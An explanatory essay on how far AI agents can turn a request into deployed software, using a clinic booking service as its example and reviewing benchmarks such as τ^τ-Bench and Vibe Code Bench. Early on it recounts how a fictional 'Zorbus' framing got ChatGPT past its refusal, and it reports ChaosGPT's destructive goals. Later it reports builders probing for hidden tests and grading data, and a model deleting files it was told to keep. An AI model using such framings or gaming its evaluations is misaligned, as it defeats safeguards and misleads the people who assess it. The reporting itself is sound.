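# Can AI systems write and deploy working software that acts in the real world?

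## The difference between code and a program that acts on the world

Large language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and they produce new text in reply to a request. Computer programs are also text, so these systems can write them, and programming has become one of their main uses. But written code does nothing by itself. It has to run on a machine, reach the people and accounts it is meant for, and keep working after its author has moved on to something else. How far AI systems can take a job from a person's request to a running service is a broader question than whether they can write code, but people often answer it with evidence about writing code alone.

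In an early case of this, in December 2022, within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, an engineer named Zac Denham got the chatbot to write a plan for eradicating humanity, with matching Python code. ChatGPT refused the direct request. *How an Engineer Coaxed ChatGPT into Writing a ‘Humanity‑Destruction’ Plan*, by Programmer DD, recounts that Denham then invented a world called Zorbus, with an AI called Zora that resembled OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, and asked how Zora would eradicate humanity. ChatGPT listed five steps, including breaking into computer systems, seizing weapons, disrupting communications and sabotaging transport. It would not write the code until Denham added that nobody needed to run it.

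If anyone had run the code, very little would have happened. Programmer DD describes it as high-level and not directly runnable. In high-level code, a single line can call a function named after a whole step of the plan, such as seizing weapons, but the function itself must contain the code that carries out that step. If nobody has written the function, Python stops at that line and reports an undefined name. If the function exists but is empty, Python runs it without an error and the program ends normally having done nothing, which is much easier to mistake for success.

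Denham then asked for lower-level code, got some, and concluded that continuing the conversation could in theory produce the rest. That conclusion seems hasty. Low-level code for breaking into a computer has to exploit a particular flaw in a particular computer, and a story about Zorbus doesn't provide those details. A person or program has to find them by examining the computer itself.

### A program that runs and does nothing it is for

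Another ChatGPT program, written for a similar request, is more instructive because it would run. A reader posted it in the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Optimality is the tiger and annoying the user is its teeth*, after asking for the short Python program that a superhuman AI in a story might write to take over the world. ChatGPT produced three blocks of code, whose effects on an ordinary Linux machine are described below.

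The first block sends a ping, a small message asking for a reply, to every internet address of the older, four-number kind, from 0.0.0.0 to 255.255.255.255. It keeps a list of the addresses that answer. The program tries the roughly 4.3 billion addresses one at a time, which would take about 136 years at one second each. The list would also include about 16 million entries for the machine itself, because Linux treats every address that begins with 127 as its own.

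The second block tries to log in to each listed machine as "root", the account with full control. A comment in the code describes this as using default login credentials, but the command contains no password. If a machine required a password, the program would wait until a person typed it.

The last line runs a command called "launch_missiles", which does not exist. The program also runs it on its own computer, not on any of the machines it has supposedly broken into. Linux would report that it could not find the command, but the program would ignore this, and Python would finish without an error.

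The post above that comment has a milder example of the same thing. A user had ChatGPT role-play a paperclip maximizer, an AI from a thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. ChatGPT added, unasked, a function called "check_legality", and the user joked that this solved the problem of making AI safe. One commenter objected that law deals with human agents, so such a function can't take a paperclip maximizer's plan as input. The commenter has a point, and it applies to many other programs. A function's name is easy to write, and a reader who skims will credit the program with whatever the name suggests.

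So there are four things to keep apart:

1. Text that looks like code. Denham's program, on Programmer DD's description, was this.
2. Code that runs. The computer gets through it without stopping on an error, as it would (given 136 years and a patient typist) with the missile program.
3. A program that meets its specification. A specification is a description of how the program itself must behave, stated in terms of its inputs and outputs.
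4. A deployed program that changes something outside itself. Deployment means turning program files into a running service that its users can reach. A change outside the program, such as a sent message, a payment or a deleted record, is a side effect.

These don't always build on one another. The missile program would fail any specification that mentioned missiles, but it would still have side effects, because it would send billions of unwanted pings and repeatedly try to log in to other people's machines. A program can also meet its specification fully without ever running outside its author's laptop.

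### Giving the model hands

In 2022, ChatGPT could only write text, so a person had to copy out its code, run it and bring back the result. In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that automated these steps for OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a system is now called an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop of acting, reading the result and choosing the next action. It acts through tools, which are operations that ordinary software carries out for the model, such as opening a web page or running a file. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files, memory and limits.

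One Auto-GPT user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to Futurism, its tools included web browsing and reading and writing files. It looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other agents to help with the research. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its only effect on the world at that point was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

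Two tweets are not much, but they differ in kind from Denham's plan because strangers could read them. To post them, the software needed a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets a program act under someone's account. An agent that tweets about world domination uses the same parts as one that sends dentist reminders. GPT-4 was also a weak model by the standard of 2026, so ChaosGPT is poor evidence about what agents can do now. It does show that the ability to act came from somebody connecting the model to an account, not from the model's text becoming more dangerous.

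### The clinic

A more ordinary program is a better example for the rest of the subject. Suppose a small clinic wants a service that texts patients before their appointments, reschedules them on request, and takes deposits so that fewer people miss them. The clinic is the client, the party that wants the software and holds the requirements. The operator is whoever directs the AI system that builds the software and sets that system's purpose. The operator might be the clinic's own manager or a contractor.

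A requirement is what someone wants to be true in the world once the program is running. The clinic wants its doctors not to sit idle, and it wants to avoid patients who are angry about money. Neither requirement is about software. Someone has to work out from them what the program should do, and it is surprisingly hard to say exactly when they have got that right.

In the 1990s, software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave distinguished between the environment and the machine, and their distinction is still the standard one in teaching. By their definitions, as given in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, the environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based thing that the project will build and connect to it. Requirements are entirely about the environment, which Zave, looking back on the pair's 1997 paper *Four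 Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, calls "the only thing" that matters for them.

The relation between the parts fits on one line. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

W, S ⊢ R

In the formula W, S ⊢ R, R is the requirement, or what the client wants. S is the specification, and W is the set of assumptions about the world that hold whether or not anybody builds the program. The comma means "and", and the turnstile, ⊢, means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. The formula therefore means that if the world is as W describes and the machine behaves as S specifies, R will be met.

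W, R and S also differ in grammatical mood. W is in the indicative because it describes how things are. R and S both express wishes, but S may mention only what the machine and the world have in common. The clinic's program can hand a text to the phone company, receive a reply and change an entry in the calendar. It cannot observe whether a patient has died, is annoyed or is on a bus. Requirements are nearly always about things the program cannot observe, so W has to connect them to things it can.

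### How a correct program fails

Take one of the clinic's requirements and work it through.

- **R:** Every patient who loses a deposit has first read a warning.
- **S:** Two days before each appointment, the program texts the patient that missing it will cost the deposit. The program keeps a deposit only if the phone company has reported that text as delivered, the patient has not cancelled, and reception has not marked the patient as present.
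- **W:** A delivered message has been read.

If a patient loses a deposit, then by S the phone company reported the warning as delivered, and by W the patient read it. So every patient who loses a deposit has read a warning, which is R.

The reasoning is valid, but W is false. A delivery report means, at best, that a phone accepted the message. That phone may be an old one in a drawer, or it may belong to the patient's daughter, whose number went on the form three years ago. Or the text may have arrived among forty others and gone unread. The program still keeps the deposit, as S specifies, so a tester who compares the program with S line by line will correctly find no fault. But the patient has lost the deposit without seeing a warning, so R has failed.

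The formula is still correct, because it guarantees R only when W holds. When W is false, R may come true by luck, since most patients do read their texts. The clinic could therefore run the service for months before the first complaint, which is a large part of why false assumptions are hard to catch.

The program could rely on a safer assumption if S changed so that it kept a deposit only when the patient had replied to the warning. W would then claim only that whoever replies has read the message. That is closer to the truth, though some phones send automatic replies while their owner is driving. However, a patient who never answers texts could never lose a deposit, and those may be the same patients who fail to turn up, which would work against the clinic's wish to be paid for empty hours. Somebody at the clinic has to choose between the two wishes, because programming skill can't settle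 the question.

If W contains a contradiction, every statement follows from it, including R. For example, if W includes both the assumption that the number on file always belongs to the patient and the assumption that a child's number on file belongs to a parent, R can be "proved" whatever the program does. The formula is therefore useful only if the assumptions are consistent with one another and with S.

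The programmer's half of the job can be described in the same way. Godfrey and colleagues base their teaching on a later paper, from 2000, that Jackson and Zave wrote with C. and E. Gunter. It adds the program, P, and the platform it runs on, M, which together must imply S. A false assumption can cause failures in this half too. If the code assumes that the server's clock shows local time, but the clock is set to another time zone, a reminder meant for the afternoon may go out at three in the morning. So the clinic gets what it wants if the program is right, the platform is as the programmer assumed, and the world is as everybody assumed. A model that writes code supplies P, but somebody still has to find out what the platform and the world are actually like.

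A good model may supply much of W as well, especially the assumptions that hold for phones and patients in general. Its training text surely contains plenty of remarks about unread messages, and a current model asked to review the clinic's deposit rule might well raise the problem before anyone lost money. The model helps much less with facts about this clinic, which nobody has written down.

### Programs inside a human activity

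Some programs hardly need a W. In 1980 Meir Lehman, who had studied how software developed at IBM, published a paper called *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* that sorts programs into types on roughly this basis. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) sets out the definitions. (The letter S in Lehman's scheme names a type of program and should not be confused with the S in the formula.)

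An S-type program is one whose function a specification formally defines. Sorting a list of names is an example, because we can check whether the list is in order without referring to the outside world. With a P-type program, such as a weather forecaster, people can state the problem precisely, but any solution has to work from an approximation of the real world. An E-type program, such as the clinic's service, mechanizes a human or societal activity and is embedded in the real world.

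The label matters because an E-type program changes the conditions it was designed for. Before the clinic had reminders, patients wrote their appointments on the kitchen calendar and a receptionist called the ones who tended to forget. Once the texts start, patients stop writing appointments down and the receptionist stops calling. Six months later the service fails for a day, and more people miss their appointments than if it had never existed. The code and the specification are the same as before, but the program has changed W. "Finished" has a clear meaning for an S-type program, but for the clinic's service it means something more like "right for now", so somebody has to keep checking it.

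Software engineers have long known this. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog summary that borrows Lehman's title, described the problems as just as current as they had been forty years earlier and said people would probably still be grappling with them in another sixty. Language models have since made code far less work to produce, but the clinic's service is still a different kind of problem from sorting.

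A booking program still contains many small, self-contained problems, like sorting a list. One function takes an appointment time and works out when to send the reminder. Another takes a list of bookings and returns the free slots. Current models write isolated functions like these reliably. When the inputs and expected outputs are clearly specified, the code usually passes even held-out tests, which the builder never sees. Whole applications are more demanding, and benchmarks score them separately. Little debate remains about whether AI can write single functions. The debate is now about the other steps, from finding out what the client wants to keeping the service running.

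### What the clinic needs besides code

First, the service needs a host, a computer that stays on and connected. This is usually rented space in a data centre, with an account and a bill. Once the program runs there for actual patients, it is in production, meaning it is the live system with real users, data and money. A test copy can behave just like production, but a mistake in production can harm people or lose them money.

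To send texts and take deposits, a program needs a phone number that can text in bulk, from a company that will want to know who is sending the messages. It also needs a payment account in the name of a person or business and linked to a bank. Each of these comes with a credential. An agent can set up much of this itself if its harness gives it the tools and the operator provides the credentials. The operator has to decide how many to provide, because a credential that lets an agent refund one deposit may also let it refund all of them.

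The specification may provide for YES and NO, but patients will also send "ok but can my husband have it instead", "who is this?", a thumbs-up, or an answer on Friday to Tuesday's question. Sooner or later somebody will reply to an appointment reminder with a description of chest pain. The clinic could put a language model inside the service to read such messages, which would be a separate use of AI. If an agent builds the service, its work can end once the service is built, whereas a model inside the service has to handle every patient's messages every day and could make a mistake on any unusual reply.

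Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. When the service charges a patient twice, the patient needs a person who can look into it, return the money and, if necessary, switch the service off. Software cannot take on that responsibility, and if nobody has agreed to, the patient will ring the receptionist, who may not know that a program collects the deposits.

The clinic also runs on rules that only its staff know. One doctor leaves early on Thursdays, though the calendar shows the hours as free. One patient cannot read, so reception always phones. The practice manager waives the deposit for patients who have been coming for twenty years, but has never told anyone that this is a policy, because it was only a habit until someone proposed to automate it. Each of these belongs in W or R, and a builder who works only from the clinic's written request will miss them all.

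## Finding out what the program has to do

The clinic's Thursday rule would take a line or two of code, but a builder can't write it before learning that the doctor leaves early. The calendar doesn't show this. It may be in an email from two summers ago, or the receptionist may know it. Most organisations' requirements are similarly scattered across handbooks, fee spreadsheets and old conversations with customers, and some are known only to the people who do the work. Those people wrote the records for each other, without a future program in mind.

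The records also disagree. The clinic's leaflet may ask for 24 hours' notice of a cancellation while its website asks for 48, and in practice the receptionist may accept a phone call on the morning of the appointment. Staff can work around this for years, but a program needs a definite rule for when to return the deposit. A builder that doesn't notice the conflict will settle it by accident, probably by following whichever document it opened first.

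### A test with a client in it

In September 2026, Princeton University and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents for businesses, published a test of this work called *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026). The test gave AI systems 53 jobs. In each job, a coding agent (the "builder") had to deliver a working customer-service agent (the "service agent") for a simulated airline, shop, phone company or bank. The builder had up to eight hours, no internet and no human help.

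The researchers began with a complete set of rules for each business and split it into single facts, such as the size of one fee. Language models then wrote these facts into 2,868 records of the kinds a business keeps, including handbooks, support calls, email threads, screenshots, flowcharts and recorded meetings. The text alone runs to more than 5.5 million tokens, or several million words. Many records contain no rule. In the bank's material on cash-machine fees, only 26 of 86 items contain one.

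In one thread from the bank's chat system, an employee asks why they can't apply a second credit to a customer's account. One colleague blames a software release. Another replies that the tool resets overnight, so the credit will go through tomorrow. Dozens of messages later, somebody pins the correct answer: the tool allows one credit per account per conversation, and then blocks further credits to that account for 14 days. A builder that searches for the tool's name and reads only the first few replies could easily program the overnight reset.

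In 20 of the 53 jobs, the researchers took some facts out of the records and gave them only to a simulated client, a language model that plays a busy operations manager. The client can also tell the builder which version of a rule is current where the records conflict, and confirm or reject the builder's reading of certain rules that people often get wrong. It answers specific questions plainly but volunteers nothing, and if the builder asks for a list of the rules, it points back to the records.

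In 14 of the jobs, the builder also inherits an earlier, flawed version of the program. In ten, the business's programming interface, which the service agent uses to look up and change customer data, does not behave as documented. For example, the interface may report that a request timed out even though the booking went through.

Every job also has a serving budget, a limit on the average amount the finished service agent can spend on model use per conversation. The builder chooses from up to about twenty models. Without a budget, according to the paper, the builder could give all the rules to one of the best models and be nearly done. On the tightest budgets, the builder has to get good behaviour out of cheap models.

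### How the scoring works

The researchers score each job by putting the service agent to work. Between 19 and 134 simulated customers, none of whom the builder has seen, come to it with problems such as a flight to cancel or a fee to dispute. As in Sierra's older τ-bench tests of conversation, the agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the right information. The score is:

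S = max(0, (1/|T|) Σ r(π, t) − p)

S is the score here, not the specification. The service agent is π, T is the set of held-out conversations, and r(π, t) is the agent's reward for conversation t, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The first part of the formula is therefore just the share of conversations that the agent passed. The penalty for overspending is p:

p = max(0, c̄/b − 1)

Here b is the budget per conversation and c̄ is the agent's average spending per conversation. An agent that stays within its budget gets no penalty. Suppose the budget is 0.082 credits, as in some of the shop jobs, and the agent spends an average of 0.1025. That is 25% over budget, so p is 0.25, and an agent that passed 60% of its conversations would score 35%. Because c̄ is an average, an agent can go over budget in one conversation without penalty if it spends little enough in others. But the penalty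 is steep enough that an agent that passes half its conversations scores zero if it spends one and a half times its budget.

### What the results compare

The best builder was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the company's programming harness. Its service agents scored 23.9% on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, in the Codex harness, scored 22.0%, but its builds took 48 minutes on average, compared with more than three and a half hours for Claude Opus 5. Reference agents that an expert made with a model's help scored 82.2%.

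| Business | Jobs | Facts in the rules | Claude Opus 5 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Shop | 6 | 119 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Phone company | 6 | 155 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Bank | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% | 79.8% |
| All jobs | 53 | 3,328 | 23.9% | 82.2% |

The bank supplies two-thirds of the jobs, so it lowers the average a lot. If each business counted equally, Claude Opus 5 would score about 46%. The 23.9% result would be a misleading estimate of the chance that an AI-built service agent does its job, because it depends heavily on how much the builder has to find out. The builder came fairly close to the reference when there were 119 facts to find, but its agents were almost useless when there were nearly 3,000.

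The comparison with the expert needs care because the company and the paper describe it differently. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, the blog post that announced the benchmark, attributes the 82.2% to the same class of model working with an engineer "with deep context". According to the paper, this engineer was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the facts that the builders had to recover. The paper calls the result an oracle reference and warns against reading it as average human performance. The score also reflects the strongest agent found for each combination of business and budget level, while each builder had one attempt per job.

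The 82.2% shows that the jobs are feasible within budget for somebody who already knows the requirements, but not how well a person would find those requirements. A human developer who started from the same records might score well below 82%, because people also skim.

The published scores are also a little old. Sierra's post links to a leaderboard, but as of early December 2026 there seem to be no public results for newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A second benchmark, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It also had coding agents build other agents from written requirements, and none came close to meeting the requirements. Some of the programs looked complete but contained hardly any working code.

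### Searching without reading

On the jobs that covered the whole bank, builders opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files. They ran 22 to 53 keyword searches and worked from the results. The service agents they built passed one conversation in 93. When a customer asked one of them to recommend a card, it replied that it had no verified catalogue of the bank's own credit cards.

Keyword search is a sensible way to find things in code, because a function has the same name wherever it appears. A rule in a phone transcript, however, may share no words with the question it answers. The builder then has to read the transcript to learn that it contains a rule, but the search results don't show which files the search missed.

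The builders did read code thoroughly. In the builds that Shi and colleagues audited, every builder that inherited a program read all of it within its first twenty steps, while opening less than 5% of the business records. It then replaced the program's main parts without ever running it. Two of the inherited airline programs would have scored 12% and 36% if left unchanged, so some of their parts worked, but the builders had no way to tell which ones because they hadn't run the programs first.

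### Questions that nobody asked

On the jobs where 20 to 25 requirements were known only to the client, no builder asked more than four questions before delivering. Messages to the client made up 0.3% of everything the builders did. They asked only when they found a contradiction or a reference to a missing document, and not always then. One builder listed what it still needed to know in a planning file but didn't ask the client about any of it. Another searched three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, called the gap "inherent to the task" and carried on, although the client would have given it the figure, $2,500, if asked.

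Scores rose with the number of questions asked. Across the jobs with a client, builds with no questions averaged 0.16 and builds with four or more averaged 0.50. For jobs on which the reference agents scored at least 95%, Sierra reports that builds scored 5% with no questions, 15% with one and 25% with two.

The finer breakdown probably rests on very few builds, because only four of the client jobs in the paper's task list have a reference score that high. A builder that asks may also be more careful in general, so some of the difference could come from that care rather than from the answers. But the answers must account for part of it, because they were in none of the records and a builder that didn't ask could only guess.

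A run by GPT-5.6-sol on one of the shop jobs is a good example because so little went visibly wrong. The client held 19 of the requirements. After four minutes the builder asked two sensible questions, about the exact sentence for handing a customer to a human and about how long refunds take. The client answered both, and the builder asked nothing else. It wrote ten test conversations, which could check only the rules it knew about. Its service agent passed all ten, and the builder delivered it after 18 minutes of a possible eight hours. The agent scored 59.7%, against 85.8% for the reference.

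Asking the client questions also helped builders deal with the faulty programming interfaces. Every builder noticed when a booking timed out, and those that reported it to the client learned how to check whether the booking had gone through. The others had to guess, and one delivered an agent that told a customer a booking had failed when it had succeeded. No builder noticed a less obvious fault, in which search results continued on another page, although the marker for that page appeared in one builder's own test transcript.

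### The first design that ran

About 92% of the builds used the same simple design, in which one model receives the rules and loops through actions until the conversation ends. Most builders picked a cheap model they were familiar with. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, 96% of builds ran on an OpenAI model.

The builders managed the budget badly. Twenty-one builds overspent, and for ten of them the penalty wiped out an otherwise positive score. One builder's tests repeatedly showed its agent passing 49% of conversations but spending three times the budget. The builder submitted the agent anyway and scored zero. Underspending was more common. The average service agent used between 38% and 76% of its budget, depending on the builder, while the reference agents used 96%. The unspent money could have paid for a stronger model.

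In 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the harness, the builder tried at least once to find the hidden test conversations or learn how the grading worked. None of these attempts succeeded, because the researchers had kept that data off the machine.

In a separate experiment on a phone-company job, the score rose from 31% to 67% after a builder received one line of advice: route by intent, and review tool calls. This means the program should work out what the customer wants before choosing which of its parts will handle the request, and check each action before taking it.

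### Missing ability or missing habit

The advice taught the model no programming, so the model could evidently have built the better design all along but didn't attempt it until prompted. The failure therefore looks like a habit rather than a lack of ability, which would make it easier to fix.

However, the advice came from people who already knew what a good design looked like. One of the inherited programs contained the same kind of routing, but the builder called it a defect and removed it. The complaint may have been fair, since that program guessed the customer's intent from a single keyword, but the routing itself was a good idea. A better test would use advice that anybody could give without knowing the answer, such as "build three different designs and measure them". If that also doubled the score, a standing instruction would solve much of the problem. Otherwise, the builder would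 still need somebody who knows the answer. Even 67% is well short of the reference agents' scores, which were above 90% on the phone-company jobs.

The case for habit is stronger when it comes to asking questions. The main brief for the shop job above, printed in the paper, tells the builder to treat the folder of files as the inventory of available materials and does not mention that the client might know things the files leave out. The builder had a tool for messaging the client. An experienced contractor would have used it without being told, but a system that follows its brief closely has some excuse for not doing so.

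Agents ask more questions when their instructions make room for them. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang et al., 2026) gave six older models vague requests for software and allowed 16 questions per job. Claude Opus 4.8 asked about 13 on average. The most realistic of these tests, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the original freelancer, and told the agents to clear up critical details with a simulated client before coding. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test on 67 jobs, and Claude Opus 5's did on 63. Sierra's jobs were different, so the gap between 63% and 23.9% can't all be due to the instructions.

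For two smaller models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Share of jobs fully passed | No client | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably overstates how much not asking questions would hurt in ordinary work, because the tests call the finished program in an exact way that an agent could hardly guess. The agents in the last two columns were told to ask questions, with no fixed limit, and still scored 26 and 32 percentage points lower than when they had all the requirements from the start. An agent can follow an instruction to ask questions and still not know what it has failed to ask about. Across all nine models in the study, agents typically stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

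Getting the answer isn't always enough either. Peng and colleagues gave agents every answer the client could have supplied, attached to the original vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than with one complete, orderly document. The agents had to assemble the pieces, remember them and turn them into code, and they lost some requirements in the process. That looks more like a limit of ability, at least in those older models.

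Training may help with both. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, scores agents on whether they ask about real gaps without asking needlessly. Training a fairly small model on that score improved its questions and raised the share of tasks it completed, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. So the failure to ask anything at all is probably mostly a habit, and may not last long. Knowing when one has asked enough seems harder, but this result suggests models can learn at least some of it.

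### What to ask the clinic

Suppose that the builder has the clinic's written request, its leaflet and website, the calendar, and a year of entries from the book in which reception records deposits. It might ask:

- The leaflet says 24 hours' notice and the website says 48. Which do you apply, and what happens if somebody rings at eight on the morning itself?
- Eleven patients missed appointments last year and got their deposits back. Why those eleven?
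- One doctor's calendar is open until six on Thursdays, but nobody has had a Thursday appointment after three. Can the program offer those hours?
- Which patients do you phone because a text wouldn't work?
- When a parent or a daughter makes the bookings, whose number is on file?
- Who reads a reply that the program can't interpret, and how soon? What if it mentions chest pain?
- If the program charges somebody twice, who can return the money?

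The list leaves out the obvious question, whether the deposit rule has any exceptions, because it probably wouldn't work. The practice manager would honestly say no, having never thought of the waiver for twenty-year patients as a rule. The question about the eleven patients is better because it concerns things that happened, and the manager can look at the names and see what they have in common. But a builder can ask it only after reading the deposit book closely enough to notice those patients.

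Sierra's simulated client is easier to interview than the clinic's manager because it has a written list of what it knows and answers correctly when a question touches an item on it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that every rule in their benchmark exists somewhere, either in a record or with the client. The manager has no list, and the clinic may never have decided on a rule for some cases, such as a deposit from a patient who has since died. The builder's question then starts a discussion among the staff, and the answer may take a week.

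The timing of the builder's questions also matters. When Li and colleagues let their two smaller models alternate between asking questions and coding, the share of jobs passed fell from 49% to 26% for one and from 39% to 13% for the other. The researchers suspect that the agents confused the current requirements with assumptions they had since corrected. For now, a builder should probably settle as much as it can before writing code, but it won't settle everything. In the original Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. The clinic's manager may well think of the patient who can't read only after seeing the builder's draft of the text message.

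## Building a complete application and extending it

Once the builder has asked its questions and has most of the clinic's requirements, it can start writing the program. Agents do this in a loop familiar to human programmers. For the clinic's service, the loop might go roughly like this.

The agent first writes a plan for tables of patients, appointments and deposits, a page where reception can see the day's appointments, and an hourly job that sends any reminders due. It creates perhaps forty files and installs packages, which are pieces of other people's code for common tasks such as drawing a calendar or connecting to a payment company. Then it starts the database, the program that answers requests and the pages that staff will see. When something fails to start, the agent reads the error message, finds that two packages need different versions of a third, changes a version number and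 tries again. The calendar now appears, but nobody can sign in, so the agent reads the next error.

How the agent responds to those errors matters a lot. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tests how well they build applications. Its results page, *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), lists the most common mistakes in the builds its staff inspected. Most models got some installation commands wrong on the first try. The best models usually got them right by the second or third try, while the worst wasted much of their session on them. Some models kept changing files until time ran out and ended without a working program. Others submitted their work early, with plenty of turns left.

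*Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes some odder failures by that year's models. GPT-5 sometimes ran a command that never finishes and waited for it until its five hours ran out. Gemini 2.5 was prone to deleting the whole project, including settings files it had been told to keep, and starting again.

### A fault in none of the functions

One mistake on Vals AI's list is worth following in detail, because it could not happen to a single function.

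Developers usually pack each part of an application into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs, so that it behaves the same on any computer. The clinic's service might have one container for the pages and another for the database. Docker, the usual software for this, can start them together from one settings file.

The pages run in the visitor's browser, so they need the database's address. The tool that assembles the pages must write the address into them while Docker is building the container. An agent may instead put the address in a settings file and pass that file to the container with an option called "env_file". This works for many programs, but Docker applies those settings only when the container starts. By then the pages have already been assembled, with a blank where the address should be.

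The container starts without an error. The sign-in page appears, a receptionist types her password, and nothing happens.

The agent can fix this in a line or two, either by supplying the address as a build setting or by putting the settings file in the folder from which the tool builds the pages. According to Vals AI, the best models worked this out, but weaker ones got stuck for many turns or never solved it.

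A test of the sign-in function alone would pass, because the test supplies the address. In the application, the address has to come from elsewhere, and here it arrives too late. The mistake is small, but if nobody can sign in, the calendar, reminders and refunds behind the sign-in page are useless, however good their code is.

### One page in, a working application out

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes the test these examples come from. The test has 100 specifications for web applications, such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation service and a purchase approval tool. Each is under a page long and reads as if a non-programmer had written it. Fifty are public, but the score comes only from the other fifty, which Vals AI keeps private.

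The agent works in its own container with a terminal and a browser. It can use Supabase for sign-in, a database and file storage, Stripe in test mode for payments, and a mail program that catches outgoing messages instead of sending them. The credentials are already in place. The agent has up to five hours or 1,000 turns for each application. Some early models were still adding features when time ran out and scored zero, so Vals AI began warning models when they had 30 minutes left.

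A second AI agent then opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through its tests. In one test for a social network, it creates an account, writes a post, comments on the post and signs out. A test has about ten such steps on average. An application that doesn't start fails all its tests. Otherwise its score is the share of tests it passes, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications.

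When the paper appeared in March 2026, the best of 16 models was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with 61.8%. By 3 December, Vals AI's leaderboard had 53 models on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%. These are some of the others:

| Model | Rank | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 83.52% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 80.88% | $19.73 | 61 min |
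| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 80.23% | $6.76 | 24 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 79.48% | $3.23 | 48 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 | 78.57% | $7.92 | 44 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 | 74.64% | $0.58 | 16 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 70.41% | $33.88 | 88 min |

With only 50 applications, gaps of a point or two mean little. The price differences are more striking, since the DeepSeek model scores within nine points of the leader at about a fortieth of the cost.

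Claude Opus 5 is in the table because it was the best builder in Sierra's test of finding requirements, with a score of 23.9%. The tasks differ in many ways, but it must matter a lot that Vibe Code Bench's page of specification contains everything the tests check, so the agent has no requirements to find out. Vals AI also prescribes the main tools, because applications built in too many different ways were hard to grade consistently. The test therefore isolates building, and to do equally well for the clinic, an agent would first need somebody to write such a page.

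### The pass mark moved

Scores from different versions of this benchmark are not comparable, because Vals AI changed the grading on 23 November 2026. Until then, an application passed a test if at least 90% of the substeps worked. Now every substep has to work.

That change can have a large effect on the pass rate. Suppose a test has ten substeps and each works with a probability of 97%, independently of the others. The chance that at least nine work is about 97%, and the chance that all ten do is about 74%. In practice substeps are not independent, since a broken sign-in makes every later substep fail, but the example gives an idea of how much forgiving one mistake per test mattered.

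Other changes favoured the models being tested. A second model now reviews each failed check against the screenshots and other records, and discards failures caused by the testing agent. Vals AI also repaired or removed steps that were ambiguous or impossible. The March paper gave some reason to worry about the grader. Human reviewers agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of substeps, with the official grading model on about 86%, and with GPT-5.2 as the grader on only 36%.

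Vals AI then regraded the applications it already had, without asking the models to build them again, and all the scores fell. Claude Fable 5's score dropped from 90.35% in June, as recorded in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), to 75.30%. Comparing its old score with Claude Fable 5.2's new one would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had got worse. Comparing GPT-5.3-Codex's 61.8% in March with the 83.52% in December probably understates progress too, because GPT-5.3-Codex would presumably score lower under the new rule.

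### Trying the thing out

In the March paper, which analyzes build failures in more detail, applications tended to work almost completely or hardly at all. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores were most often between 0 and 12.5% or between 87.5% and 100%. Better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their applications scored zero. A single early fault can keep most of an application from working, as the missing address did.

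In the applications that started, 47% of the failed tests involved a feature the agent had left out. Another 20% came from problems with sign-in or user roles, and 15% from the application blocking something it should have allowed, most often because the database's access rules were wrong. Only 2% came from incorrect data or faulty logic behind the pages. That figure may be too low, because a testing agent that clicks through the pages as a single user won't notice every wrong entry in a database.

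Across the 16 models, those that more often opened their own application in a browser while building it also scored higher. The correlation was 0.72, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it stayed the same after the researchers controlled for how long each model worked. The number of edits a model made was barely correlated with its score (0.09). The sample is small, and a generally better model may both test more and build better. But testing plausibly helps, because an agent that tries to sign in to the clinic's service will discover the missing address within a minute, while it could reread its own code for an hour without noticing the problem.

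Payments and email made the work much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of tests on the 37 applications that needed no outside service and 30% on the seven that needed both payments and email. The clinic's service would also need both. A payment company reports back later in a separate message, so the application has to keep its own records consistent with the company's.

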